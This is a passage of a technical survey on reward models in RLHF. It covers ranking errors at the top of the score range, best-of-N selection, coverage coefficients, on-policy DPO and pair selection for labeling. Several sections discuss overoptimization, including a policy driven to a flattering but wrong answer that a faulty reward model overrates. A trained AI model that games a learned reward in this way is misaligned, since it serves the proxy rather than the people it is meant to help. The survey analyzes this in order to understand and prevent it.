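Zhang and colleagues compare a correct ranking of answers with rankings that reverse all of them, only a top band, or only a bottom band. Errors in the top band do little harm at first, but reduce the win rate as the policy moves further from the reference policy. If the top 10% are in the right order, the win rate approaches the best possible curve at moderate KL, even if the rest are reversed. With the top 40% in order, it is nearly optimal across the KL range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking high-quality answers accurately is enough to guide RL.

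But reversing a band keeps every mistake inside it. When the bottom 90% are in reverse order, the worst answer rises only to the 90th percentile, still below every answer in the top tenth. Apart from the complete reversal, none of the patterns lets a terrible answer score as an excellent one. The same formula can test this case by swapping the best 1% of answers with the worst 1%:

| Ranking mistake | Win rate at 1.3 nats | Win rate at 3.6 nats |
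|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 64% | 99% |
| Top 10% reversed | 89% | 91% |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 81% | 36% |

A distance of 3.6 nats is roughly that of best-of-100 selection. At that distance, reversing the order of the top tenth of answers lowers the win rate by 8 percentage points. Even unlimited optimization would leave the win rate at 90%, because the answer the reward model scores highest would be at the 90th percentile. The swap affects only 2% of answers but lowers the win rate by 63 points.

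The four-answer example has the same problem. The reward model that scores D at 4 correctly ranks C above B and B above A, but the policy still produces D 80% of the time. The claim of sufficiency therefore holds only if the highest-scoring answers are the best ones. Developers have to make sure that the reward model gives bad answers low scores as well as ranking good ones, and they can't check this with a test that contains only good answers.

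The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* support the more modest claim that learning to tell very good answers apart helps. They use rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, instead of a Bradley-Terry reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric and refined it by looking for differences between pairs of strong answers, and GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each new answer met. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, against the rubric scores, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B.

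On medical prompts, the initial rubrics led to a win rate of 21.7%. Refining them with one pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, raised it to 22.4%, while one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 26.5%. Four pairs from strong models gave 31.4%, and four pairs from a more varied set gave 34.4%. The win rate on finance prompts rose by a similar amount, from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined. Refining the rubrics with several varied pairs delayed the decline.

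Zhang and colleagues checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 1,000 prompts. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four strong pairs, counting ties as errors. On pairs from the base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. This mostly fits the theory, but the varied pairs gave the highest win rates despite slightly lower accuracy on strong answers (47.9%), a difference that could be chance. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which isolates the effect of the rubric, as a gold reward model does, but doesn't show whether people would agree.

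### The highest scores in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection makes the role of the highest scores easy to see, because it leaves the policy unchanged and only searches its output. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward of the selected answer as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the learned score. At N = 64, about 47% of selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until N is near 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can decline only if Q bends downward somewhere, so a larger N never hurts if higher scores always go with higher average quality.

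Whether Q bends downward depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus noise unrelated to quality, and true rewards have an upper limit. With Gaussian noise, the true reward of the selected answers approaches that limit as selection gets stronger. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often, and the true reward levels off above the average for random answers. With still heavier tails, such as those of a Student-t distribution, an extreme score eventually carries almost no information about quality, so the true reward falls back to that average.

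Noise can do more damage when its size depends on answer quality. If the errors are Gaussian but vary most on the worst answers, then as N grows, the highest scores come from those answers and best-of-N becomes worse than picking at random. D is a small version of this case. In one of the simulated failures, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same effect for questions with a definite right answer. They give correct and incorrect answers separate Gaussian score distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among correct answers beats the highest among incorrect ones. Selection first improves and then fails when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers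 vary more. The highest incorrect score catches up at roughly

N ≈ exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Small changes in the spread of scores move the crossover a long way. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of incorrect answers is 1.25, the reward model ranks 73% of correct-incorrect pairs correctly, and the crossover is near N = 3,000. If it is 1.5, the ranking accuracy is still 71%, but the crossover is near N = 7. The formula estimates where the two maxima meet, so the exact best N may differ.

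Real reward models fail in this way less often than one might expect from the simulations. Gui and colleagues analyzed existing pools of 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five tasks with checkable answers, covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. They found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. Their statistic for the highest scores was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on N would help. But pools of 32 cannot reveal faults in the top 0.1%, and best-of-32 moves the policy at most about 2.5 nats from the reference.

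They also scored larger pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems. Correctness did not clearly decline with any of the four reward models when they received both the question and the answer. When the model based on Tulu received only the answer, correctness on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. This decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, which suggests that the unfamiliar input format caused it.

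Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers have close to the maximum learned score. They recommend cautious selection for such prompts and more aggressive selection where high scores are rare. Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates the crowding near the maximum for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule. They report that it outperforms fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference. Their tail describes only the learned scores, whereas Gui and colleagues need labels that show how good the high-scoring answers are.

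### Why accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead

Most reward model benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. In the four-answer example, both faulty reward models correctly rank 96% of differing pairs from the reference policy, because C and D are equally rare. When each is tested on pairs from the policy optimized against it, the model that overrates D ranks only 6.5% correctly, while the model that underrates C ranks nearly all of them correctly because C has almost vanished. On-policy accuracy therefore reveals the more harmful error but not the less harmful one.

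Accuracy also does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a third reward model gives every answer one tenth of its true reward. It ranks every pair correctly under any sampling distribution, but at β = 0.5 its scores are too close together to move the policy much. The regret is 0.54, which is higher than the regret from misjudging C. Dividing β by ten would fix this completely, but developers could not tell that from a perfect accuracy score. Best-of-N selection would not have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

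Two reward models can also perform similarly on familiar data but differ on new answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by policies trained with DPO. The ordinary models won 52% of the comparisons on held-out data from the training source. On data from other sources, they won about 95% and were 3 percentage points more accurate on average. The researchers then used each kind to label answers for two further rounds of DPO, starting from the same policy. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model reached a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implied rewards.

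### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The regret formula describes the policy at the end of optimization, but a real training run may stop long before that, so the speed of learning also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that this speed depends on the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers. If nearly all likely answers get the same score, the policy gradient is small, so the policy learns slowly.

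Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount, whether true or learned, grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's answers, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on training time tenfold. A reward model can rank all answers correctly and still make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives almost equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. A very inaccurate reward model can make learning much faster if it gives one good answer a far higher score than all others. The proof that an inaccurate model can be faster assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer.

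Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the initial policy instead of the original dataset. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking of answers but artificially compressed the gaps between their rewards. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

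| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the initial policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the initial policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the initial policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

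Training only on the policy's own answers doubled the reward variance and improved accuracy on those answers by 7 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers by 13 points, so this reward model would have ranked last on a benchmark built from the dataset. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

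These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. That model helps make the correlations with accuracy negative, and the researchers note that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. Their results also concern the initial policy, so they do not show what new comparisons from a later policy would add.

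Early in training, some learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward under a learned reward model levels off sooner and may decline. High reward variance helps a policy change quickly, but the change can lower the true reward. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Training on it raised its own score the most, but did not raise the true reward the most. The best choice of reward model also differed between starting policies, which a single benchmark ranking cannot show.

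### Benchmark scores and results after training

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than they predict RL results. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one correct answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these best-of-16 tasks.

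Malik and colleagues trained the same language model by PPO with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good policies. The reward model's origin made a larger difference. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different model family branch than the policy or trained on different prompts, even for some of the highest scorers on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues call this an on-policy effect, although it concerns whether the base models and prompts match, not whether the comparisons come from the current policy.

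The contrast may arise because best-of-16 stays close to the starting policy, while PPO can move further away. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and low reward variance could also contribute by slowing learning.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results for another set of 17 reward models, used with GRPO, a method related to PPO that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' performance, while accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60%.

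*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone only weakly predicted performance after RLHF. A score that also included reasoning quality had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one dataset, HelpSteer3. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own test predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

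These correlations are hard to compare because the studies use different reward models, policies and final tasks. The last two also introduce the measures that performed best, so independent tests on other policies would be more convincing. For RL, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model to a base model and prompts that match the policy, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

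## What a fixed dataset leaves unlearned

With unlimited comparisons, a well-specified reward model recovers the true reward from any sampler that covers and connects the answers. Real datasets are finite, so such a model can still be badly wrong about answers the sampler rarely produced. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage and mismatch with the target policy among the fundamental challenges of learning from any static dataset. In RLHF, the target is the reward-tilted policy, but most fixed datasets contain answers from the reference policy or earlier models. The number of these comparisons developers need depends on how far the target policy is from the policy that produced the answers.

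### Coverage coefficients

A coverage coefficient measures how much more often the target policy π gives certain answers than the sampling distribution μ does. It can be the largest ratio of the two probabilities or the average one:

C_max = max over y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

C_avg = E_(y from π) [ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ]

Both equal 1 when the two distributions are the same, and C_avg never exceeds C_max. The previous two sections used such ratios to limit how far a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. With e(y) for the error on an answer, the limits are

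E_π[e²] ≤ C_max · E_μ[e²]

and, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|E_π[e]| ≤ √C_avg · √(E_μ[e²])

In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error on the sampling distribution typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Keeping the first bound unchanged after the policy moves therefore takes C_max times as many comparisons.

These ratios grow quickly with the length of an answer, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the optimized policy makes each token of an answer 1.05 times as likely as before, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely (1.05²⁰⁰). At 400 tokens the ratio is about 300 million. If a ratio of 17,000 is typical of the policy's answers, the KL divergence is about 9.8 nats, close to the distance that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000.

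The ratios treat every answer as a separate case, but a reward model can learn about one answer from another with similar features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* therefore uses a feature-level coefficient, the smallest C for which

V(π) ≤ C · V(μ)

where V is the covariance matrix of the answers' features. The inequality means that in no direction do the features vary more than C times as much under π as under μ. This coefficient is never larger than C_max and may be much smaller. In the earlier straight-line example, optimization moved a normal distribution from a mean of 0 to a mean of 3. C_avg is then e⁹, or about 8,100, and C_max is infinite. The variance of the feature stays at 1, though, so the feature-level coefficient is also 1.

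The true reward was curved, and the line fitted to comparisons from the reference policy misranked most pairs from the optimized policy. If the true reward had been linear, comparisons from the reference policy would have been as informative as those from the optimized one. A low feature-level coefficient is therefore reassuring only when the reward model is well specified.

### Coverage in a generalization bound

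*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the average ratio to bound the gap between a policy's measured score and its true KL-penalized value. The bound has three parts. The first comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and answers. The second comes from clipping extreme values of the KL penalty, a common way to stabilize training. The third is the reward-shift error, which equals √C_avg times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The exact KL penalty is the same under the true and learned rewards, so it cancels from this third part.

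Tang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average error cannot exceed 1. With C_avg at 17,000, the multiplier is about 131, and the bound is informative only if the root-mean-square error is below 0.008. Developers cannot easily check whether it is, because comparisons do not show the rewards themselves. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also does not yield a rule for how many labels to collect.

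Their analysis also separates changes in prompts from changes in answers. The multiplier is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. Suppose programming questions make up 5% of the labeled prompts but half of the prompts that users send. The prompt factor is then about 2.3, even if the policy has not changed. Sampling new answers to the old prompts would reduce only the policy factor.

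The bound applies to the value of a single policy, whereas regret is the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen one. Because the chosen policy scores highest under the learned reward, its regret is at most the amount by which the reward model overrates it plus the amount by which the model underrates the best policy. Comparisons therefore need to cover both policies' answers, or they will miss errors like the underrating of C in the four-answer example.

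### How new labels improve the next round's coverage

The coefficients above describe one sampler and one target. If developers collect new comparisons after each update, the sampler changes too. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues analyze DPO in this setting. In each round, the current policy generates n pairs of answers, evaluators label them, and DPO fits the next policy to that batch. The base policy remains the reference throughout.

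Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labels in every round come from their true preferences.
- The best policy tilts the base policy by a weighted sum of known features, and the weights lie within a distance R of zero. The policy class therefore contains the best policy exactly.
- The features vary in every direction under the best policy, so comparisons can determine every weight.
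- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the policy's weights move away from the best ones.
- Each DPO fit finds the exact minimum of its loss.

Let r be the distance between the current weights and the best ones, and C(r) the worst feature-level coefficient among policies within that distance. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r). After a batch of n comparisons, the new distance is roughly

r_new ≈ √( C(r)/n )

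apart from factors for the number of features, the reward scale and the required confidence. A smaller r lowers C(r), so the same number of comparisons in the next round gives a more accurate policy.

To see how strong this effect can be, set those other factors to 1 and suppose that C(r) = e^r and R = 8. The base policy's coefficient is then about 3,000. With 3,000 comparisons in each round, the errors are:

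| Total comparisons | Each batch from the current policy | All from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 0.030 | 0.70 |
| 9,000 | 0.019 | 0.58 |

Matching the third-round error with pairs from the base policy alone would take more than 8 million comparisons.

Kim and colleagues also prove that this disadvantage does not come from DPO. Any method that learns only from the base policy's pairs needs at least about C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to bring the error below ε. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of

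R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε)

up to logarithmic factors, when the true rewards are bounded. They describe the difference as an exponential separation in overhead, because the factor multiplying C(R) falls from 1/ε² to a logarithm. The total still grows as 1/ε² when developers want high precision. On-policy sampling removes the coverage coefficient from that term, which saves a lot only if the base policy covers the best policy poorly.

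The first batch still has to contain about C(R) comparisons. If the base policy almost never gives a certain kind of answer, sampling from it won't supply the evidence needed to make that answer more common. Earlier results that Kim and colleagues cite show that online learners have this initial requirement too. Many developers could collect enough comparisons for a coefficient of 17,000, but not for one of 300 million. When coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the analysis supports using a large first batch, smaller batches after it and a large final batch for precision.

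The lower bound describes an unfavorable case. In one version of the proof, the base policy gives a single answer almost every time, while the best policy chooses nearly evenly among many. Most pairs then contain the same answer twice and give the learner no information. An ordinary base policy may give much more varied answers. A fixed dataset from another source may also do better, because the bound then depends on that source's coverage. Kim and colleagues show that drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance removes the coverage term and needs only two rounds. Computing that distribution requires solving a design problem over all possible answers to every prompt, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

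If no policy in the class exactly matches the best one, the analysis leaves an additional error. Unlike the error from having too few comparisons, this error would remain even with more rounds.

Kim and colleagues also compared the two approaches on real models, with a reward model supplying the labels. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, while three passes of DPO over a fixed dataset reached 41.3%. In a summary experiment, the fixed-data policy stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. These results fit the theorem, but in the summary experiment the on-policy method received new labels in all five rounds, while the fixed-data method reused those from the first. The on-policy method's advantage there could therefore come partly from having more labels.

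### Learning the tilted distribution from feedback

Kim and colleagues bound the error at the end of training. If people use the policy while it is still learning, the losses during training matter too. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, add up those losses over T rounds. In each round, the learner tilts a base distribution by its current reward estimate, draws one answer and observes that answer's true reward plus noise. The loss in each round is the regret derived in the previous section, β times the KL divergence from the learner's distribution to the best tilted distribution.

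In the standard version of this problem, the learner tries to find the single best answer, and its total regret typically grows as √T. For a tilted target with fixed β, total regret can grow as slowly as log T. The rates differ because regret depends differently on uncertainty about the reward, which is typically about 1/√t after t rounds. In the standard version, the regret in each round is proportional to that uncertainty, which adds up to about 2√T. For a tilted target, it is proportional to the squared error divided by β, which adds up to about log T. After 10,000 rounds, the two sums are 200 and about 10, before problem-dependent factors.

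The total regret over T rounds is at most about the smaller of √(DT) and D/β, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the complexity of the reward functions considered. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the β here.) As β gets smaller, the target approaches the single best answer, and the bound grows as √T for more rounds.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove this bound for two ways of handling uncertainty. The learner can tilt by the highest reward for each answer that is still plausible given the data, or by a reward function drawn at random from those that fit the data. For a greedy learner, which tilts by its best estimate, the bound contains an extra factor of e^(C/β), where C is the range of possible rewards. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the greedy learner underestimates a good answer, it may produce that answer too rarely to correct the mistake. Ordinary RLHF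 optimizes the reward model's estimate without allowing for uncertainty, so it most closely resembles the greedy learner.

These results are further from practice than those of Kim and colleagues because the learner observes noisy rewards directly instead of comparisons and can sample exactly from any tilted distribution. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh report no experiments and leave open whether any method could improve on their bounds. They cite a separate analysis by Wu and colleagues that covers greedy sampling with preference feedback.

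### Diminishing returns from the reference policy's answers

Aouad and colleagues measured how much the true reward improves as a dataset grows. Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If π_0 is the reference policy, M the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow, the gain over π_0 is at most

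σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The best of m independent normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so doubling the number of answers raises the expected maximum only slightly. According to the formula, developers should let K grow in proportion to log M. With a smaller K they miss possible gains, and with a larger one they risk overoptimization.

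Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the fixed reference policy, wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They trained reward models on datasets of different sizes, used each model for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192.

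For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak gain:

| Function f(M) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it means going from M comparisons to M⁴, or from 1,000 to a trillion. If the gain is proportional to log M, doubling it takes only M², or a million. For the smallest reward model, the two curves fit almost equally well, and the difference is not statistically significant. With larger reward models and noise-free labels, √(log M) fits better in the statistical tests. The fitted curves also include a constant a, so neither calculation follows exactly from the measurements. The data support steeply diminishing returns between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but they are a weak basis for predicting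 the gain from a trillion.

All of these comparisons came from the reference policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, which rules out reward-weighted sampling. The law therefore describes the gain from adding more comparisons of the same kind, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. The number of comparisons and the variety of prompts increased together, so their measurements don't separate the two effects. Choosing N by its gold reward also gives the best result possible with perfect stopping, and a developer without a gold model could not be sure of reaching it.

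The theory differs sharply from Kim and colleagues' in how much a reward model can learn from one comparison. If rewards are independent, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, but if they depend on a few features, each comparison helps to score every possible answer. Real language models lie between these extremes, so the benefit of new on-policy comparisons depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

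### Can on-policy sampling help without new labels?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) challenges an explanation that the coverage results might suggest, that online methods do better because they learn from better data. In ordinary RLHF, the policy keeps producing new answers, but a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them, so neither the answers nor the scores add information about human preferences. Fitting a reward model can only lose information from the original comparisons. On this reasoning, fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does, should work at least as well.

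They prove that under idealized conditions the two approaches give the same policies. As in DPO, every policy defines a reward, here log π(y|x). Suppose that the available reward models are exactly the ones that the available policies define. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that best fits them. Optimizing this reward with an entropy bonus, which favors varied answers, gives a policy proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂ itself, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct fitting. A second theorem extends the result to a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, provided that the policy class contains the best unrestricted fits. The equivalence holds even when the data has poor coverage, because both methods minimize the same loss on the same pairs.

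Online DPO nevertheless did better than offline DPO in their experiments. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and loss for both methods. In the online method, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter offline model's summaries to human-written ones in 49.7% of comparisons. A second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2%. Online DPO reached 56.1% when it began from the same starting model and 59.3% when it began from the offline-trained policy.

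Swamy and colleagues argue that the gain arises because, for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so a network may learn a good reward function even when there are too few comparisons to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for a simple reward, so it has far fewer candidates than direct fitting. They prove that, if reinforcement learning can reach those policies exactly, this procedure is equivalent to fitting the comparisons directly within the smaller set.

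Some evidence supports the idea. Reward models much smaller than the policy gave nearly the same best-of-N results as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would vanish if checking were no easier than writing. When they limited summaries to two words, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the model could not see. Online training scored 0.352, and offline DPO scored 0.354.

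Neither test isolates the proposed cause. Limiting answers to two words also makes coverage problems much smaller, since a ratio of 1.05 per token grows only to about 1.2 over four tokens. If online DPO helps by training the policy on answers it currently gives, its advantage should therefore also shrink on short answers. The ROUGE-L test keeps summaries at their usual length, but a reward model without access to the reference summary may be too inaccurate to improve any policy. Swamy and colleagues also tested five other explanations, including a special value of online samples and easier optimization. They consider these factors insufficient to explain the whole gap but do not claim to have ruled them out.

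The equivalence theorem is consistent with the coverage results because Kim and colleagues assume new labels in every round, while Swamy and colleagues keep the human data fixed. The theorems also concern different quantities. Kim and colleagues bound the distance from the best policy, whereas Swamy and colleagues show that two methods reach the same minimum of a training loss. That minimum may be far from the best policy when the dataset covers that policy poorly. In the linear setting of Kim and colleagues, RLHF and DPO would return the same policy from the same fixed comparisons, and the lower bound would apply to both.

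Kim and colleagues also analyze on-policy training in which a fixed reward model supplies the feedback. In this setting, their error bound never falls below the reward model's error, no matter how many rounds of sampling are run. Such training can still bring the policy closer to what the reward model favors, as in the summarization experiments, but it cannot reveal how people would judge the new answers.

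## Choosing which answers to compare

Learning how people judge new answers requires new labels, which usually cost far more than generating more answers. Developers with a limited labeling budget must therefore choose which pairs of answers evaluators compare. They can draw both answers from the current policy, or pair a policy sample with a reference sample. They can also generate many answers and label only the best against the worst, or the pairs they expect to be most informative.

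### Close pairs and easy pairs

A label adds little when one answer is so much better than the other that almost every evaluator picks it. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that the information in a comparison depends on both the variance of the label and the difference between the two answers' reward gradients. The variance is σ(z*)σ(−z*), where z* is the true reward gap, and it is largest when the two answers are equally good and the label is a coin flip. In a linear reward model, the gradient difference is the difference between the two answers' features.

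These two quantities often pull in opposite directions. Suppose the reward is a single feature with a true weight of 1, so that answers differing by z* in the feature also differ by z* in reward. The information that one label gives about the weight is then z*² times the variance:

| Reward gap | Evaluators who prefer the better answer | Label variance | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
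| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The most informative pair here is fairly easy to judge, because very similar answers differ too little in the feature to reveal its weight. With several features, two answers can be close in quality and still differ in many ways. For example, a short, direct answer and a longer one with examples may be equally good, so the label shows how evaluators weigh brevity against detail. A label comparing two paraphrases of the same answer would be just as noisy but provide almost no information.

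Developers don't know the true gap before they collect the label, so they have to estimate it with the learned reward, which may be wrong about exactly the pairs that matter.

### Which errors each kind of pair can reveal

In the earlier four-answer example, one reward model overrated D, a flattering but wrong answer, and another underrated C, the excellent one. The reference policy gave each of them 1% of the time. The table shows how often different samplers would put each misjudged answer in front of evaluators, after the policy has been optimized against the faulty model:

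| Source of the pair | D against another answer, when D is overrated | C against another answer, when C is underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Two reference samples | 2% | 2% |
| Two policy samples | 32% | 0.0015% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring of 8 policy samples | 83% | 0.006% |
| One policy sample and one reference sample | 79% | 1% |

Comparing two policy samples reveals the overrated answer far more often than comparing two reference samples. Most of the labels are still wasted, because 64% of the pairs compare D with itself. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight samples avoids this, but it requires generating four times as many answers. It works well here because the reward model's highest-scoring answer is overrated. If the scores were right at both extremes, most of these labels would only confirm the model's predictions.

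Methods that sample only from the policy would not find C in a realistic number of comparisons, because it appears in about one in 69,000 pairs of policy samples, compared with one in 100 single samples from the reference. Pairing a policy sample with a reference sample therefore tests the answers the policy now produces most often, while still showing evaluators some that it has almost stopped producing.

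Xie and colleagues proposed this kind of pairing in 2024. According to Feng and colleagues, the method also changes the DPO loss to encourage optimism, meaning that it favors answers that could still turn out to be good.

### How PILAF chooses pairs

Feng and colleagues start from a mismatch between fitting preferences and improving the policy. They work with DPO, so r̂ = β log(π/π_ref). For answers a and b, let ẑ be the learned reward gap and v the difference between the gradients of their learned rewards. The gradient of the true penalized objective is

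∇J*(π) = (1/2β) E_(a,b from π) [ (z* − ẑ) v ]

The direction in which gradient descent on the preference loss moves the parameters is

−∇L_μ = E_(a,b from μ) [ (σ(z*) − σ(ẑ)) v ]

Both gradients are averages of v, but the true objective weights each pair by the error in the reward gap, while the preference loss weights it by the error in the predicted probability. The sigmoid is flat at large gaps, so the loss gives little weight to errors on pairs that the model scores far apart. As a result, the two gradients generally point in different directions when both answers come from the current policy, which is the usual choice.

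For small errors, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

σ(z*) − σ(ẑ) ≈ σ′(ẑ)(z* − ẑ)

The unwanted factor is the slope σ′(ẑ). It cancels if the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to π(a)π(b)/σ′(ẑ). Such a sampler is possible because the reciprocal of the slope is a simple sum:

1/σ′(ẑ) = 2 + e^ẑ + e^(−ẑ)

The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from the policy. The exponentials correspond to pairs in which one answer comes from a policy tilted towards high learned reward and the other from a policy tilted towards low learned reward:

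π⁺(y) = π(y) e^(r̂(y)) / Z⁺ and π⁻(y) = π(y) e^(−r̂(y)) / Z⁻

Multiplying these gives π⁺(a)π⁻(b) = π(a)π(b)e^ẑ/(Z⁺Z⁻). The theoretical version of the method, called T-PILAF, draws a tilted pair with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) and an ordinary pair otherwise. Since the order of the two answers doesn't matter, averaging over both orders gives the density

π(a)π(b) (2 + e^ẑ + e^(−ẑ)) / (2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻))

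which is proportional to π(a)π(b)/σ′(ẑ), as required. Weighting each prompt's loss by 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ removes the remaining factor that varies between prompts. Gradient descent on the preference loss then approximates gradient ascent on the true objective.

Relative to ordinary policy sampling, the method draws a pair with a learned reward gap of 3 about 5.5 times as often as a pair with no gap. Drawing more of these easy pairs makes up for each label carrying less information, though it may seem to contradict the advice to compare answers of similar quality. The labels then provide information about each difference in proportion to its importance for the policy.

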